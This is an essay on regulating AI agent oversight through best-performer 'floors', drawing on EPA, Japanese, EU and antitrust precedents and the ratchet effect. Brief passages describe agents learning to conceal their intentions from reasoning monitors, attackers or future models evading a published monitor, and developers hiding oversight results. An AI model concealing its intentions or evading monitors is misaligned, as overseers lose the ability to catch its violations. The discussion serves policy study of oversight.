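When EPA does not recalculate the floor, it can reject stricter controls because of their cost. California already required stricter controls on chromium plants, and its plants had installed high-efficiency air filters to comply. EPA considered requiring similar controls nationally but decided against it because of the cost, especially to small businesses, and the court upheld that decision. If EPA had recalculated the floor, the Californian plants would have been strong candidates for the best 12 percent, and EPA could not have rejected their results as too expensive to match.

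The industry also challenged the rule, arguing that EPA could tighten a standard only if something new had emerged since 1995, and that the filters and fume suppressants EPA listed were not new. The court accepted EPA's broader reading, which counts an old technique as a development if it has become cheaper or works better. The court also did not require EPA to connect each development to a particular number in the new limits.

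That reading would suit AI oversight well. Having a second model read every agent action is an old idea by the field's standards, but a fall in the price of running the second model could make it reasonable to require.

### Old data in new standards

Even a regulator that recomputes a floor has to decide how recent its data must be. When EPA corrected 34 boiler standards in 2022, it used data from around 2013. In the 2024 boiler case, environmental groups argued that the statute required the agency to use whatever emissions information it had, including newer results.

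The D.C. Circuit asked when this duty would end, and the groups' lawyer answered that it lasted until EPA issued the final rule. The judges objected that new results from a single boiler could then arrive the day before the rule was issued, forcing EPA to start again, and that results from another boiler could do the same after the next round. They did not believe Congress had wanted such a "never-ending loop".

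EPA also had reasons specific to the case. The other 168 boiler standards were based on the same old data, and EPA thought it unfair to hold some boilers to stricter limits only because it had made a mistake when it first set their standards. The court had also told EPA to fix the mistake promptly.

Some of the recomputed floors were looser than the faulty limits that boilers had been meeting for years. EPA kept several types of boilers at the old limits by using its power to set standards stricter than the floor. The court rejected the groups' reading, but it left for another case how old EPA's data may be and whether EPA may drop individual results it dislikes.

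The loop is a problem for AI because new results could arrive every week, but nine-year-old data would be useless. A statute could avoid both problems by setting a cut-off date. For example, it could require each floor to use every valid test result from the twelve months ending on 30 June.

### A limit that tightened and then loosened

EPA's limit on dust from coal-fired power plants is a recent example of discretionary review. EPA uses the dust as a surrogate for toxic metals such as arsenic, lead and chromium. It set the limit at 0.030 pounds per million British thermal units of heat in 2012, and reviewed and kept it in 2020, under the first Trump administration. In 2024, under the Biden administration, EPA cut the limit to 0.010. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) restored the 0.030 limit in February of that year.

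Most plants were already far below both numbers. In 2024 EPA found that the median unit emitted 0.004. Commenters on the repeal pointed out that, by EPA's 2024 analysis, at least 93 percent of the industry already met the 0.010 limit. With the 2024 rule, EPA aimed to bring the minority of plants with outdated or poorly performing controls up to the level of the rest.

In 2026, EPA did not deny that the plants were "largely overperforming". It gave two reasons for the repeal and said either alone would have been enough.

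EPA's first reason was cost. By its updated estimate, 37 units would have had to upgrade, at a total cost of $93.7 million a year. The upgrades would have removed 2,567 tons of dust a year, at about $36,500 a ton, but only 8.4 tons of the metals, at $11.1 million a ton. EPA said the cost per ton of metals was roughly ten times the highest it had ever accepted. It had turned down controls at $10 million a ton for oil refineries and $7 million a ton for iron and steel plants. It also rejected its own 2024 argument that the power sector's size and revenues justified a higher price.

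The other reason was the low cancer risk, which EPA's 2020 study put at no more than 0.3 in a million from these metals at any coal plant. The Act sets a threshold of one in a million for EPA's review of the risk that remains after its first standards. EPA concluded that below this threshold, a stricter limit is "necessary" only if it is cheap by past standards.

EPA also went further than the courts on recomputing floors. Early in the document, it says a technology review does not require it to recompute them, which matches the case law. But in a later reply to critics, it says the review "does not allow" it to, a question the 2015 ruling had left open. A new floor would have been strict. The best 12 percent of units cannot average more than the median, so the floor would have been at most 0.004 before any allowance for variability, less than half the limit that EPA repealed as too expensive.

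Critics disputed most of this, noting that EPA had accepted far higher prices for mercury, up to about $64 million a ton, and higher prices for dust in another industry. EPA replied that mercury was not a fair comparison. The American Lung Association's *Petition for Reconsideration of EPA's Final Rule* (2026), which twenty other groups joined in April, alleges that EPA's cost figures include the removal of fly ash, which plants already pay for. That would make the price per ton too high. The petitioners also argue that EPA brought the one-in-a-million test into the technology review without proper notice and refused to consider newer evidence, including its own 2025 finding that arsenic is more dangerous than it had thought.

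Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, adds that EPA never explained why it did not consider a limit between 0.010 and 0.030. EPA estimated that the repeal would save companies $670 million over ten years but put no dollar value on the harm to health. In 2024, it had estimated that the whole package of changes, which also covered mercury from plants burning lignite (a low-grade coal), would cost $790 million and bring $260 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits. Because the costs were about twice these benefits, the case for the stricter rule depended on benefits EPA could not price, above all from lower emissions of mercury and other toxic metals.

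The cost argument therefore has some force, though less if the petition is right about the fly ash. The risk argument would be more worrying in an AI law. EPA could calculate a cancer risk for each plant, but nobody can calculate the risk of an AI oversight failure, so a regulator allowed to skip improvements because "remaining risk is low" could reach that conclusion whenever it wished.

The 0.010 limit never took effect. Plants had until July 2027 to comply, but in 2025 the president exempted dozens of coal units for two years past that deadline. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program explains that the Act allows such an exemption only if the necessary technology is unavailable and national security calls for it. Health and environmental groups sued, since most of the country's coal plants were already using the technology.

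The repeal is also in court. Bloomberg Law's *Health Groups Sue EPA Over Power Plant Mercury Emissions Rule* (2026) reported the health and environmental groups' challenge on 30 March, and a coalition of states filed its own a day later. The D.C. Circuit combined the two cases. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the groups asked in May for a six-month pause so that EPA could answer their petition, and EPA and industry groups opposed the request. The case was still pending at the end of May.

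### Japan's dated targets

Japan's Top Runner programme avoids the endless small steps of a continually recalculated floor by fixing each target years in advance. Since 1999 it has set energy-efficiency targets for products such as air conditioners, refrigerators and cars. For each type of product, officials and experts find the most efficient model on the market, allow for expected technical progress, and set a target for a date usually three to ten years away. By then, the sales-weighted average efficiency of each manufacturer's products must reach the target.

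By the government's figures, air conditioners became about 68 percent more efficient between 1997 and 2004, slightly more than the 66 percent the target implied. Refrigerators improved by about 55 percent between 1998 and 2004, well above the roughly 30 percent their target implied. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, and the refrigerator figure suggests that the target was too easy. Still, the programme shows that an industry can catch up with its best product when it has a deadline.

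For the six developers, a Top Runner rule might require 2 percent by the end of 2028. Each could plan one large improvement instead of nine small ones, and the leader would know that its next good result could not change the target before then. The sales-weighted average is less suitable. It works for refrigerators because an efficient one makes up for the small amount of electricity an inefficient one wastes, but a well-monitored chat agent does not make up for a badly monitored agent with access to a company's servers.

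### Europe's reference documents

The EU regulates large industrial plants through documents on "best available techniques". Officials, companies and environmental groups exchange data on what plants achieve, and the European Commission then adopts conclusions that usually give a range of emission levels for each technique. National authorities set each plant's permit limits within that range, but may grant exceptions where the plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate.

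A range leaves room for local conditions, but it also lets authorities choose the lax end, and many did. A 2024 reform of the law requires them to set the strictest limit the plant can achieve within the range. If the range for AI oversight ran from 2 to 6 percent, authorities would probably set the limit at 6 percent without a similar requirement.

The process is slow. The Commission aims to update each document about every eight years, and plants then have four years to comply. For large combustion plants, the first document came out in 2006, the next conclusions followed in 2017, and plants had until 2021 to comply.

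### A floor that may rise but not fall

ARI's August 2026 blueprint is meant to preserve the regulator's judgment while preventing a reversal like the one at EPA. It allows particular technical standards to relax, but the public's margin of safety must never fall from one cycle to the next.

ARI also rejects averaging industry custom. Under an average, one developer's decline would lighten everyone's duty. The average of all six developers is 10 percent. If the worst developer slips from 30 to 40 percent, that average rises to 11.7 percent, while the average of the best five stays the same.

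The promise about the margin of safety becomes harder to keep as agents do more. Suppose a developer's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them serious violations, and its oversight misses 6 percent of those violations, or about 0.6 a day. If the agents take ten million actions a day a year later and nothing else changes, the oversight will miss about 6 a day. To keep the public as safe as before, the developer would have to cut its miss rate to 0.6 percent, which no developer in the example can do. A law should therefore specify whether it is the miss rate or the total number of missed violations that may not rise. Limiting only the miss rate could let total harm grow with use, but limiting the total may restrict how many agents a developer can run.

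A no-fall rule also depends on who judges the margin. When EPA restored the 0.030 limit, it said the 2012 standards already protected public health with an ample margin of safety. A regulator that wanted to loosen an AI standard could say much the same and claim it was only relaxing a technical detail, though that claim would be harder to make if the standard were a published number.

### When developers reserve the right to do less

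Several developers' safety frameworks have left room for the benchmark to loosen. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, said that the company might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

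Anthropic's policy used to contain a similar clause. If a competitor passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, because its additional contribution to the risk would then be small. The 2026 versions list some measures that Anthropic will keep regardless of what its competitors do.

Such clauses have some justification for safeguards against misuse, because a company's safeguards prevent less harm if a careless competitor already offers the same dangerous capability. This reasoning applies much less well to oversight of a developer's own agents, because a competitor's badly monitored agents do not make that developer's agents any less likely to damage the systems they work on.

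A legal floor would stop developers from relaxing below it, but they could still relax down to it, which would weaken the next calculation. If the developers with miss rates of 2, 4 and 5 percent all let them rise to the 6 percent limit, everyone would be at 6 and the recomputed floor would stay there indefinitely. A best-performer floor tightens only while some developer does better than the law requires, so a relaxation clause at a leading company affects the future standard for the whole industry. The regulator could guard against this by computing the floor from each developer's best verified result of the past two or three years, provided that the tests were equally hard.

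### Review cycles and the pace of AI

The existing cycles range from one year to more than eight:

| Regime | How often | Who decides | Can the level loosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, technology review | At least every 8 years | EPA | Yes, but not below the original floor |
| EU best available techniques | About every 8 years, plus 4 to comply | European Commission, then national authorities | Yes, in principle |
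| Top Runner | Targets 3 to 10 years ahead | Japanese government | Rarely an issue, since targets start from the best product |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | At least yearly | US government | The bill does not tie revisions to past results |
| EU Code of Practice | At least yearly | Each provider, for its own framework | Yes, if the framework remains appropriate |

An eight-year review cycle is too long for AI. A cycle ending in December 2026 would have begun in December 2018, two months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few passable paragraphs. Agencies also miss their deadlines. EPA issued the chromium standards in 1995 and did not complete the full reviews until 2012.

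Even a prompt revision takes longer than a generation of AI models. EPA proposed the stricter dust limit in April 2023, made it final in May 2024 and gave plants until July 2027 to comply, more than four years after the proposal. The repeal took eleven months from announcement to signature. Frontier developers replace their leading models every few months, so a rule made at either speed would come too late for the models it was written for.

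The EU Code handles timing better than the others. A provider must reassess its framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe the framework is no longer adequate. A new model that is much harder to monitor could therefore trigger an immediate reassessment. But the provider assesses itself, and the reassessment doesn't compare it with competitors that are doing better.

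Recalculating the benchmark every year with a common test is probably about as fast as a regulator could go without creating a never-ending loop. Developers could have three to six months to comply, which is short for a power plant but reasonable for software. The regulator would still need the power to block a new floor that would cost far more than it is worth. Under the Clean Air Act, the old standard stays if EPA does nothing. An AI law could instead have the new floor take effect on a set date unless the regulator publishes its reasons for keeping the old one.

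## Why a leading developer might hide a better method

A regulator can only base a floor on the results it sees. If the leading developer's oversight misses 2 percent of serious violations but the regulator's records show 9 percent, the floor will be too lax from the start, and recalculating it every year will not fix the error. A leading developer sometimes has good reason to want a lax floor. At other times it would gain more by disclosing its best result, because its rivals would then have to spend heavily to match it.

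### Not developing, not using, not reporting

A developer can keep a better method out of the benchmark at three different stages, and the consequences differ a good deal.

A leading developer might never develop the better method. Suppose its managers think a research project could cut the miss rate from 9 to 2 percent. They expect the regulator to demand 2 percent afterwards, so they assign the researchers to other work. Dropping the project would prove little, since companies often drop promising projects for good reasons.

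A developer could also build the method but not use it, which would keep it out of a floor like the Clean Air Act's. Kohler could probably have kept its brick kiln out of EPA's calculation by not running the scrubber when EPA asked for data. But a finished monitor, unlike an abandoned idea, leaves behind test results and code that an inspector might find.

Or the developer could use the method every day without reporting it. For the examiner's test, it might switch back to its old monitor or change the settings so that the new one catches less. This would deceive the regulator, and the company's own logs would show it.

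The choices that are hardest to detect also do the most harm. If a developer uses a method secretly, the public still gets better oversight of that developer's agents. If the developer shelves the method, nobody benefits, but it could start using the method after a serious incident. If the developer never does the research, the method will not exist when someone needs it.

### The ratchet effect

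Economists first studied this problem in centrally planned economies, where a factory that beat its quota could expect a higher one the next year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes using current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. Managers had to weigh the reward for doing well now against the more ambitious target that would follow. Economists call holding back for this reason the ratchet effect.

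For example, a developer might have a new monitor that would lower its miss rate from 8 to 4 percent. If it shows this result this year, cautious customers will bring it an extra $8 million in profit. But the regulator will then require 4 percent next year, when the developer's agents will be harder to monitor, and meeting that target will cost $12 million more than meeting 8 percent would.

If the developer values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, the harder target costs it 0.9 × 12 = $10.8 million in today's terms. Hiding the result leaves it $2.8 million better off. If the harder target added only $6 million to next year's costs, the developer would gain $2.6 million by showing the result.

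The regulator in this example takes a poor result at face value, but a more careful one would suspect that some developers hold back. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) analyses a planner who cannot commit in advance to how it will revise a firm's incentives. The firm is either productive or unproductive, and only the firm knows which. A productive firm can pass for an unproductive one by producing less in the first period, which costs it some profit. If the planner then believes the firm is unproductive, it offers second-period terms that leave the productive firm with a profit.

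Freixas and colleagues compare the cost of hiding, *A*, with its later benefit, *δπ*(*ν*). Here *ν* is the probability the planner assigns to the firm being unproductive, *π*(*ν*) is the productive firm's second-period profit given that belief, and *δ* discounts it to the present. The profit rises with *ν*, so the firm gains more from hiding when the planner is more convinced. There are three possible outcomes:

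- If *A* is no more than *δπ*(*ν*₁), where *ν*₁ is the planner's initial belief, a productive firm always hides.
- If *A* is at least *δπ*(1), the benefit when the planner is certain that the firm is unproductive, a productive firm always shows what it can do.
- If *A* lies between these two values, a productive firm hides some of the time.

To illustrate the third outcome, suppose hiding costs the AI developer $8 million this year and is worth $10.8 million if the regulator is convinced that the developer is weak, but only $6 million if the regulator remains as suspicious as it was at the start. If strong developers never hid, a poor result would convince the regulator, so hiding would pay. If they always hid, the regulator would learn nothing from a poor result, so hiding would not pay. The only stable outcome is that strong developers sometimes hide, so the regulator can't tell from a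 poor result whether a developer is strong or weak.

If a regulator could promise never to use a good result against the developer, that would remove the reason to hide it. But such promises are hard to keep because the next head of the agency or the next legislature can change the rule.

Competition can also discourage people from hiding what they can do, but it would probably help little here. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran experiments on workers who might hold back for fear that their employer would respond to higher output by demanding more or cutting pay. This holding back, known as the ratchet effect, was substantial without competition in the labour market and almost absent with it. Presumably an employer that punishes good work loses its workers to other employers. A developer can't escape a national regulator in the same way unless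 it leaves the country's market.

### What the leader gains under each rule

In these models, a firm's own result determines its future target. Under a floor based on an average, the leader's result is only one of several that determine the floor. The six developers in the earlier example have miss rates of 2, 4, 5, 9, 10 and 30 percent, and averaging the best five gives a floor of 6 percent. If the regulator records the leader's miss rate as 9 percent instead of 2, the floor loosens to 7.4 percent.

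Each percentage point the leader hides loosens the floor by a fifth of a point, as long as the leader stays among the best five. In a large industry, hiding would have almost no effect. EPA based one mercury floor for coal plants on 47 units, and a seven-point change in one of 47 results moves the average by 0.15 points.

Even with five, the leader gains little by overstating its miss rate. At 2 percent, it already meets the 6 percent floor with 4 points to spare. If it claimed to miss 9 percent, the floor would rise only to 7.4 percent, and the leader would appear to violate it. With a recorded miss rate of *r*, the floor is (*r* + 28)/5, so the leader appears to comply only if *r* is at most 7, the point at which the two are equal.

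Disclosure therefore costs the leader at most the difference between meeting a 6 percent floor and meeting a 7 percent floor. Under the earlier assumption that a year of oversight costs $60 million divided by the miss rate in percent, meeting 6 percent costs $10 million and meeting 7 percent costs about $8.6 million. A leader that stopped using its good monitor and spent only what the law required would save about $1.4 million more a year under the 7 percent floor. The three developers that have to improve would each save the same amount, so most of the savings from hiding the monitor would go to the leader's competitors.

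Yearly recalculation makes disclosure less attractive to the leader, because a floor based on honest results moves towards the leader's rate of 2 percent. If the leader hid its true result, the floor would move towards 4 percent, the next-best developer's rate. A leader that expects its future models to be much harder to monitor might want this less demanding floor.

Hiding pays much better under a rule that holds every new model to the best single result, as section 112 does for new plants. Suppose the leader's next model uses unfamiliar tools, and its monitor misses 3.5 percent of that model's violations. If the regulator knows about the leader's earlier 2 percent result, the new model breaks the limit and the leader has to delay the release. Otherwise, the limit is the second-best developer's 4 percent, and the leader can release the model at once. If a two-month delay would cost $100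 million a month, hiding the result is worth $200 million.

The dollar figures are invented, but they illustrate a real difference between the two rules. A limit based on the average lets the leader do somewhat worse with its next model and still comply, while a limit based on the best result requires the next model to at least match the leader's earlier success.

Even then, the leader benefits from hiding its method only if it is well ahead of other developers. If the second-best developer had openly achieved 2.1 percent, the leader's secrecy would barely change the limit. Unfortunately, the industry also has the most to learn from a leader that is well ahead.

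### When a leader wants a stricter rule

The same disclosure that constrains the leader can hurt its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains why a company might rather raise its rivals' costs than cut prices to drive them out. A price cut costs the company money now for uncertain profits later. When rivals' costs rise, they produce less, so the company can immediately raise its price or sell more, even if no rival leaves the market. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out at almost no cost to a company that already meets it.

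In their model, a dominant company competes with many small ones. The dominant company profits from raising everyone's costs if, at its current output, the price rises by more than its average cost does. For example, a strict oversight rule might add $4 to what rivals spend on each additional customer and $1 to the leader's average cost per customer. The leader then earns an extra $1 per customer if the price rises by $2, but loses 50 cents per customer if it rises by only 50 cents. Prices rise more when customers can't easily do without the product.

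A monitor that reads every agent action needs more computing power for each additional customer, and rivals will try to pass that cost on in their prices. The research needed to build the monitor is a one-time expense that does not raise prices in the same way, although it could drive a small developer out of the market or discourage a new one from entering.

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, combines this incentive with the ratchet effect. In the model, a regulator announces a pollution standard, and companies do research that makes it cheaper to meet. The regulator then revises the standard based on their results, before the companies compete for customers. Research lowers a company's own costs and may raise its rivals' costs by leading to a stricter standard. But the company has to pay for the research, the stricter standard raises its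 own costs too, and rivals may copy what it learns.

With a single company, the ratchet effect easily dominates. In Puller's numerical example, the company does no research, and the regulator achieves only a 77 percent cut in pollution per unit. It would have achieved 90 percent if it could have committed to a standard in advance.

With two identical competitors, the regulator achieves 97 percent without commitment and 98 percent with it. Neither company can safely hold back, because the other could then do more research and raise its rival's costs.

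That result depends on the companies being unable to copy each other. The table shows what happens in the two-company case, without commitment, as more of each company's technology leaks to the other. (The research figures have no natural unit, so only the comparison matters.)

| Share of technology that leaks | Research by each company | Pollution removed per unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 97% |
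| 20% | 0.06 | 96% |
| 40% | 0.04 | 95% |
| 60% | 0.02 | 93% |
| 80% | 0 | 90% |

Differences in compliance costs have a less regular effect. If the second company's costs are slightly higher than the first's, the regulator relaxes the standard to keep the market competitive, and the first company has almost no reason to do more research. If the gap is large, the first company does much more research, and the regulator sets a standard so strict that the second leaves the market. If the gap is larger still, the regulator gives up on regulating.

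Puller warns that the results depend on the model's specific equations and does not try to generalise them. A regulator that calculates a floor by formula could not relax the standard to protect a slightly weaker competitor, so a leader with a modest advantage would have more reason to show its results than it does in Puller's model.

Some companies seem to have followed this strategy. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger efficiency rules. DuPont spent more than $400 million on replacements for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, supported the international treaty to phase those chemicals out, and announced that it would begin its own phase-out a year early. Analysts suspected that it wanted to hurt smaller producers that had no replacements ready. These accounts rest partly on competitors' and analysts' claims about the companies' motives,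 and DuPont may also have cared about the ozone layer.

The oil company Unocal revealed a result but concealed a patent application related to the method. According to Puller, it applied for the patent, on cleaner gasoline, in December 1990. The following June it showed California's air regulator that refiners could cut emissions fairly cheaply by changing certain properties of their gasoline. In November 1991 the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with the patent. Unocal did not mention the patent publicly until January 1995. Courts later ruled that it could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

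An AI developer could do something similar under a floor based on miss rates. It could show that it misses 2 percent of violations, keep the monitor's design secret, and leave its rivals to pay for a licence or struggle to catch up. Nothing would leak to them, so the leader would keep the advantage that disappears further down Puller's table.

Such disclosure may also be dishonest. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) uses a formal model and data on US health and safety standards to show that companies sometimes seek stricter standards on their own products and get them by choosing which scientific information to provide. A developer whose monitor is excellent on code but poor on web browsing would have a strong incentive to emphasize the importance of code to the regulator.

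A leading developer is most likely to hide its performance if the rule would hold its next model to its own best result, if no rival is close behind, or if rivals could copy the method cheaply. It is more likely to show its performance if it can keep the method to itself, if matching the result would cost rivals much more than it costs the leader, and if customers would accept higher prices. Rivals can probably copy a good deal at present, because researchers move between the leading companies and a rough description of a monitoring technique may be enough for a skilled team to rebuild it.

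### When competitors hold back together

In the six-developer example, the leader's rivals together gain more from its secrecy than the leader does. They would therefore benefit from an agreement that no developer will outdo the others. Competition authorities have twice accused car makers of making such an agreement over pollution controls.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had signed an agreement in 1955 to share patents and technical data on pollution controls. According to the federal court in Los Angeles in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), they also agreed not to publish development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all of them consented. A company with a better device therefore needed its competitors' permission to show regulators that it worked.

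The government said this had delayed devices that were ready. TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, written when the suit began, describes a simple connection that fed unburned gasoline back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10. The car makers put it on all cars from the 1963 models, and the Justice Department alleged that they could have done so a year earlier but agreed to wait. It also alleged that executives had falsely said it was technologically impossible to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and gave in only after outside companies had developed similar devices. The car makers denied any wrongdoing.

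No court decided whether these allegations were true. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the same court noted that a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without issuing an indictment. The companies settled in October 1969, refusing to accept any clause admitting liability, and paid no fine. The settlement prohibited them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls, from sharing confidential emissions technology, and from taking joint positions before regulators.

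States and cities then sued to make the companies install controls on cars they had already sold. In 1973 the judge assumed, for the sake of argument, that the companies had agreed to some delay, but dismissed more than thirty suits because cleaning the air was outside antitrust law's purpose of protecting competition. The plaintiffs had conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue.

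The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed the settlement. It kept the ban on agreements to delay pollution controls and required royalty-free licences for patents covered by the 1955 agreement, but allowed lawful joint research. It was to expire after five years.

The European case ended with much clearer findings. JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021) reports that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group held frequent technical meetings between June 2009 and October 2014 about removing nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. According to the European Commission, they had the technology to clean the exhaust better than the law required but agreed not to compete on doing so. The technology injects a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) adds that the collusion concerned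 the AdBlue tanks.

All the companies admitted their part in the cartel and settled, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*. Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission. Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* describes the case as the first in which the Commission penalised an anti-competitive agreement on technical development. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent.

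Neither case involved a best-available benchmark. The German companies colluded under a fixed legal limit, so a company that cleaned its exhaust better would have embarrassed the others without changing what the law required of them. Under a best-available benchmark, its result would also have made the law stricter, giving the others even more reason to stop that company.

Competition law offers some protection against such pacts, but authorities learned of the European pact from a participant, and the American suit ended without a trial. A company that decides on its own to shelve a better method has no partner to report it and generally breaks no competition law.

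Both groups also used meetings that had a legitimate purpose, since engineers from competing companies have useful things to tell each other about pollution controls. Puller's model suggests that joint research is less risky when each member can also do research independently. For example, in 1989 US car makers and oil companies started a joint project on cleaner gasoline, while Unocal and another member, ARCO, continued their own work. The 1955 agreement was dangerous because any one company could stop the others from publishing or offering a device.

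### What AI developers publish and what they keep back

Leading AI developers do publish some of their oversight methods. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) reported that a monitor caught far more cheating on coding tasks when it could read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. The paper also disclosed the method's main weakness, that an agent trained to avoid suspicious reasoning may learn to conceal its intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, urged developers to keep models' reasoning readable and to report how well monitors can use it.

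When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer, they published unflattering results too. This is some evidence against a general habit of hiding safety results, although each company chose what to test and what to release.

Developers also share some information privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company can report a flaw this way without revealing how often its own monitor fails, so the agreement does little to help a regulator find the best performer. Unlike the car makers' 1955 agreement, this one was announced as a way to spread information, and nothing in the announcement gave members a veto over each other's safety measures.

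Secrecy also appears to be growing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish research and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, reportedly to protect its competitive position. This concern applies mainly to methods that make models more capable, but the line between these and oversight methods is often unclear. A technique for checking a model's work can also be used to train a better model, so a company might keep it secret for commercial reasons unrelated to regulation.

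Developers may also keep a better method secret for security reasons. An attacker who knows how a monitor scores suspicious actions can look for actions that score low. A future model might also learn about the monitor if a published description ends up in its training data. These risks are good reasons to withhold a monitor's instructions and thresholds, but much weaker reasons to withhold its overall miss rate, because an attacker could learn very little from that number about how to evade the monitor.

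The law mostly lets developers choose what to publish, as with the redactions allowed by the FRONTIER Act and the confidential reports under the EU Code. The four companies that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey may have had something to hide, but they may also have had little to report, disliked the questions or not wanted to spend the time.

None of this shows that any developer is hiding a better oversight method. Without a common test, a developer that publishes no miss rate may never have measured one that outsiders could compare with other developers' rates. Outsiders may also be unable to tell poor oversight from excellent oversight that is kept secret.

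Developers' current behaviour is also weak evidence of how they would respond to a best-available benchmark, because no AI law yet turns one company's good result into a requirement for everyone. Publishing a strong result today brings a company prestige, helps it recruit researchers and may reassure customers. Under a benchmark, the same result could also delay its next model, so some companies that now publish freely might become more careful about what they publish. The clearest sign of this would be a drop in published oversight results after a legislature announced such a rule, especially if the companies kept publishing their other safety research.

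## Rules that make disclosure pay

A regulator can demand information that a developer is withholding, or it can change the rules so that the developer loses nothing by volunteering it. Demands work best when the developer is using a better method without reporting it. They are less effective when the developer has shelved the method, and they cannot produce findings from research that nobody did. A developer that avoids such research because of the ratchet effect will do it only if good results no longer count against it.

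### What EPA can demand

EPA (2025) tells companies that Section 114 of the Clean Air Act lets it inspect plants, run tests, examine records, and require owners to submit information it reasonably needs to develop a standard. A company cannot withhold information on the grounds that it is confidential. EPA's *Pulp and Paper Clean Air Act Section 114 Information Collection Request*, sent to seven companies and other entities in November 2024, asked about their emissions and production processes. EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 114 Information Collection Request For Chemical Manufacturers* (2022) called for testing as well as answers to questions.

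Once EPA has the information, the Act requires it to keep a company's method confidential if the company shows that publication would reveal a trade secret. But emission data are public, and EPA takes these to include the rate, concentration and duration of a release. An AI law could likewise require publication of each developer's miss rate while keeping its monitor's instructions and thresholds secret.

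EPA can also ask about equipment a company has built but does not use commercially. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special rules governing certain information obtained under the Clean Air Act* (2014) cover devices used only for research and products not yet on the market. EPA may publish only as much information about them as it needs to show whether a plant complies or a standard is feasible. If a company tested an excellent filter and shelved it, EPA could therefore use the company's results to justify a beyond-the-floor standard.

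An AI regulator with the same power could ask a developer to list every oversight method it tested in the past three years that outperformed the one it uses, and to explain why it didn't adopt each of them. Asking only for the miss rate of the current monitor would not reveal a better one that the developer has but doesn't use.

### What the EU Code's reports reveal

The EU relies more on regular reports. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider gives the AI Office its unredacted safety framework within five business days of approving it. The provider also submits a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The report describes the safety mitigations the provider has implemented, their limitations, and any new mitigations it plans to add to future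 models.

A developer's report should therefore include a better monitor that it already uses, but need not include one it has shelved, since it has neither implemented that monitor nor plans to. Providers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, so comparing reports may reveal an abandoned plan. If the June report describes plans for a new monitor and the December report does not mention it, the AI Office can ask what happened. But the developer has not broken a commitment by dropping the monitor, because the Code treats information about future plans as subject to change.

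Measure 10.1 of the Code comes closest to covering shelved methods. If a provider relies on a particular practice to comply, it must keep track of why it chose that practice and give the AI Office its reasons on request, but it does not have to record the alternatives it rejected. A developer that has shelved a better monitor could truthfully answer that the one it uses is accepted best practice.

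Requiring developers to list the alternatives they tested would close much of this gap, but it could also discourage testing. If developers must report every promising result to the regulator, a cautious manager may prefer a rough trial that produces no clear number. The requirement would discourage testing less if it covered only methods that had passed a large test, such as one with 1,000 planted violations.

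### Secret methods and public limits

Confidentiality makes developers more willing to share a method with the regulator, but it creates a problem when the regulator uses the result to set a limit for others. Suppose one developer proves confidentially that its oversight misses only 2 percent of serious violations. If the regulator then holds every developer to that rate, the others must match a method they cannot see. They also can't check whether it works only because the first developer's agents are unusually easy to monitor. If the regulator ignores the filing, the limit stays laxer than it needs to be.

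EPA can sometimes release confidential information in a rulemaking. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency must first notify the company and let it comment, and then find that the information is relevant and that releasing it would serve the public interest. Publishing an oversight method could help attackers and would remove much of the leading developer's advantage, so developers that expected publication would share less.

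A better solution would be to test whether the method transfers. An independent laboratory could run the leader's monitor on recorded actions from a competitor's agents, in a secure facility where neither company sees the other's material. If the monitor misses 3 percent there, the regulator has good evidence that 3 percent is feasible for the competitor. If it misses 15 percent, the leader's result is a poor basis for a common limit. The competitor would still have to build or buy a comparable monitor, but it would not be trying to match a result that depends on the leader's own systems.

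### Protecting people who report concealment

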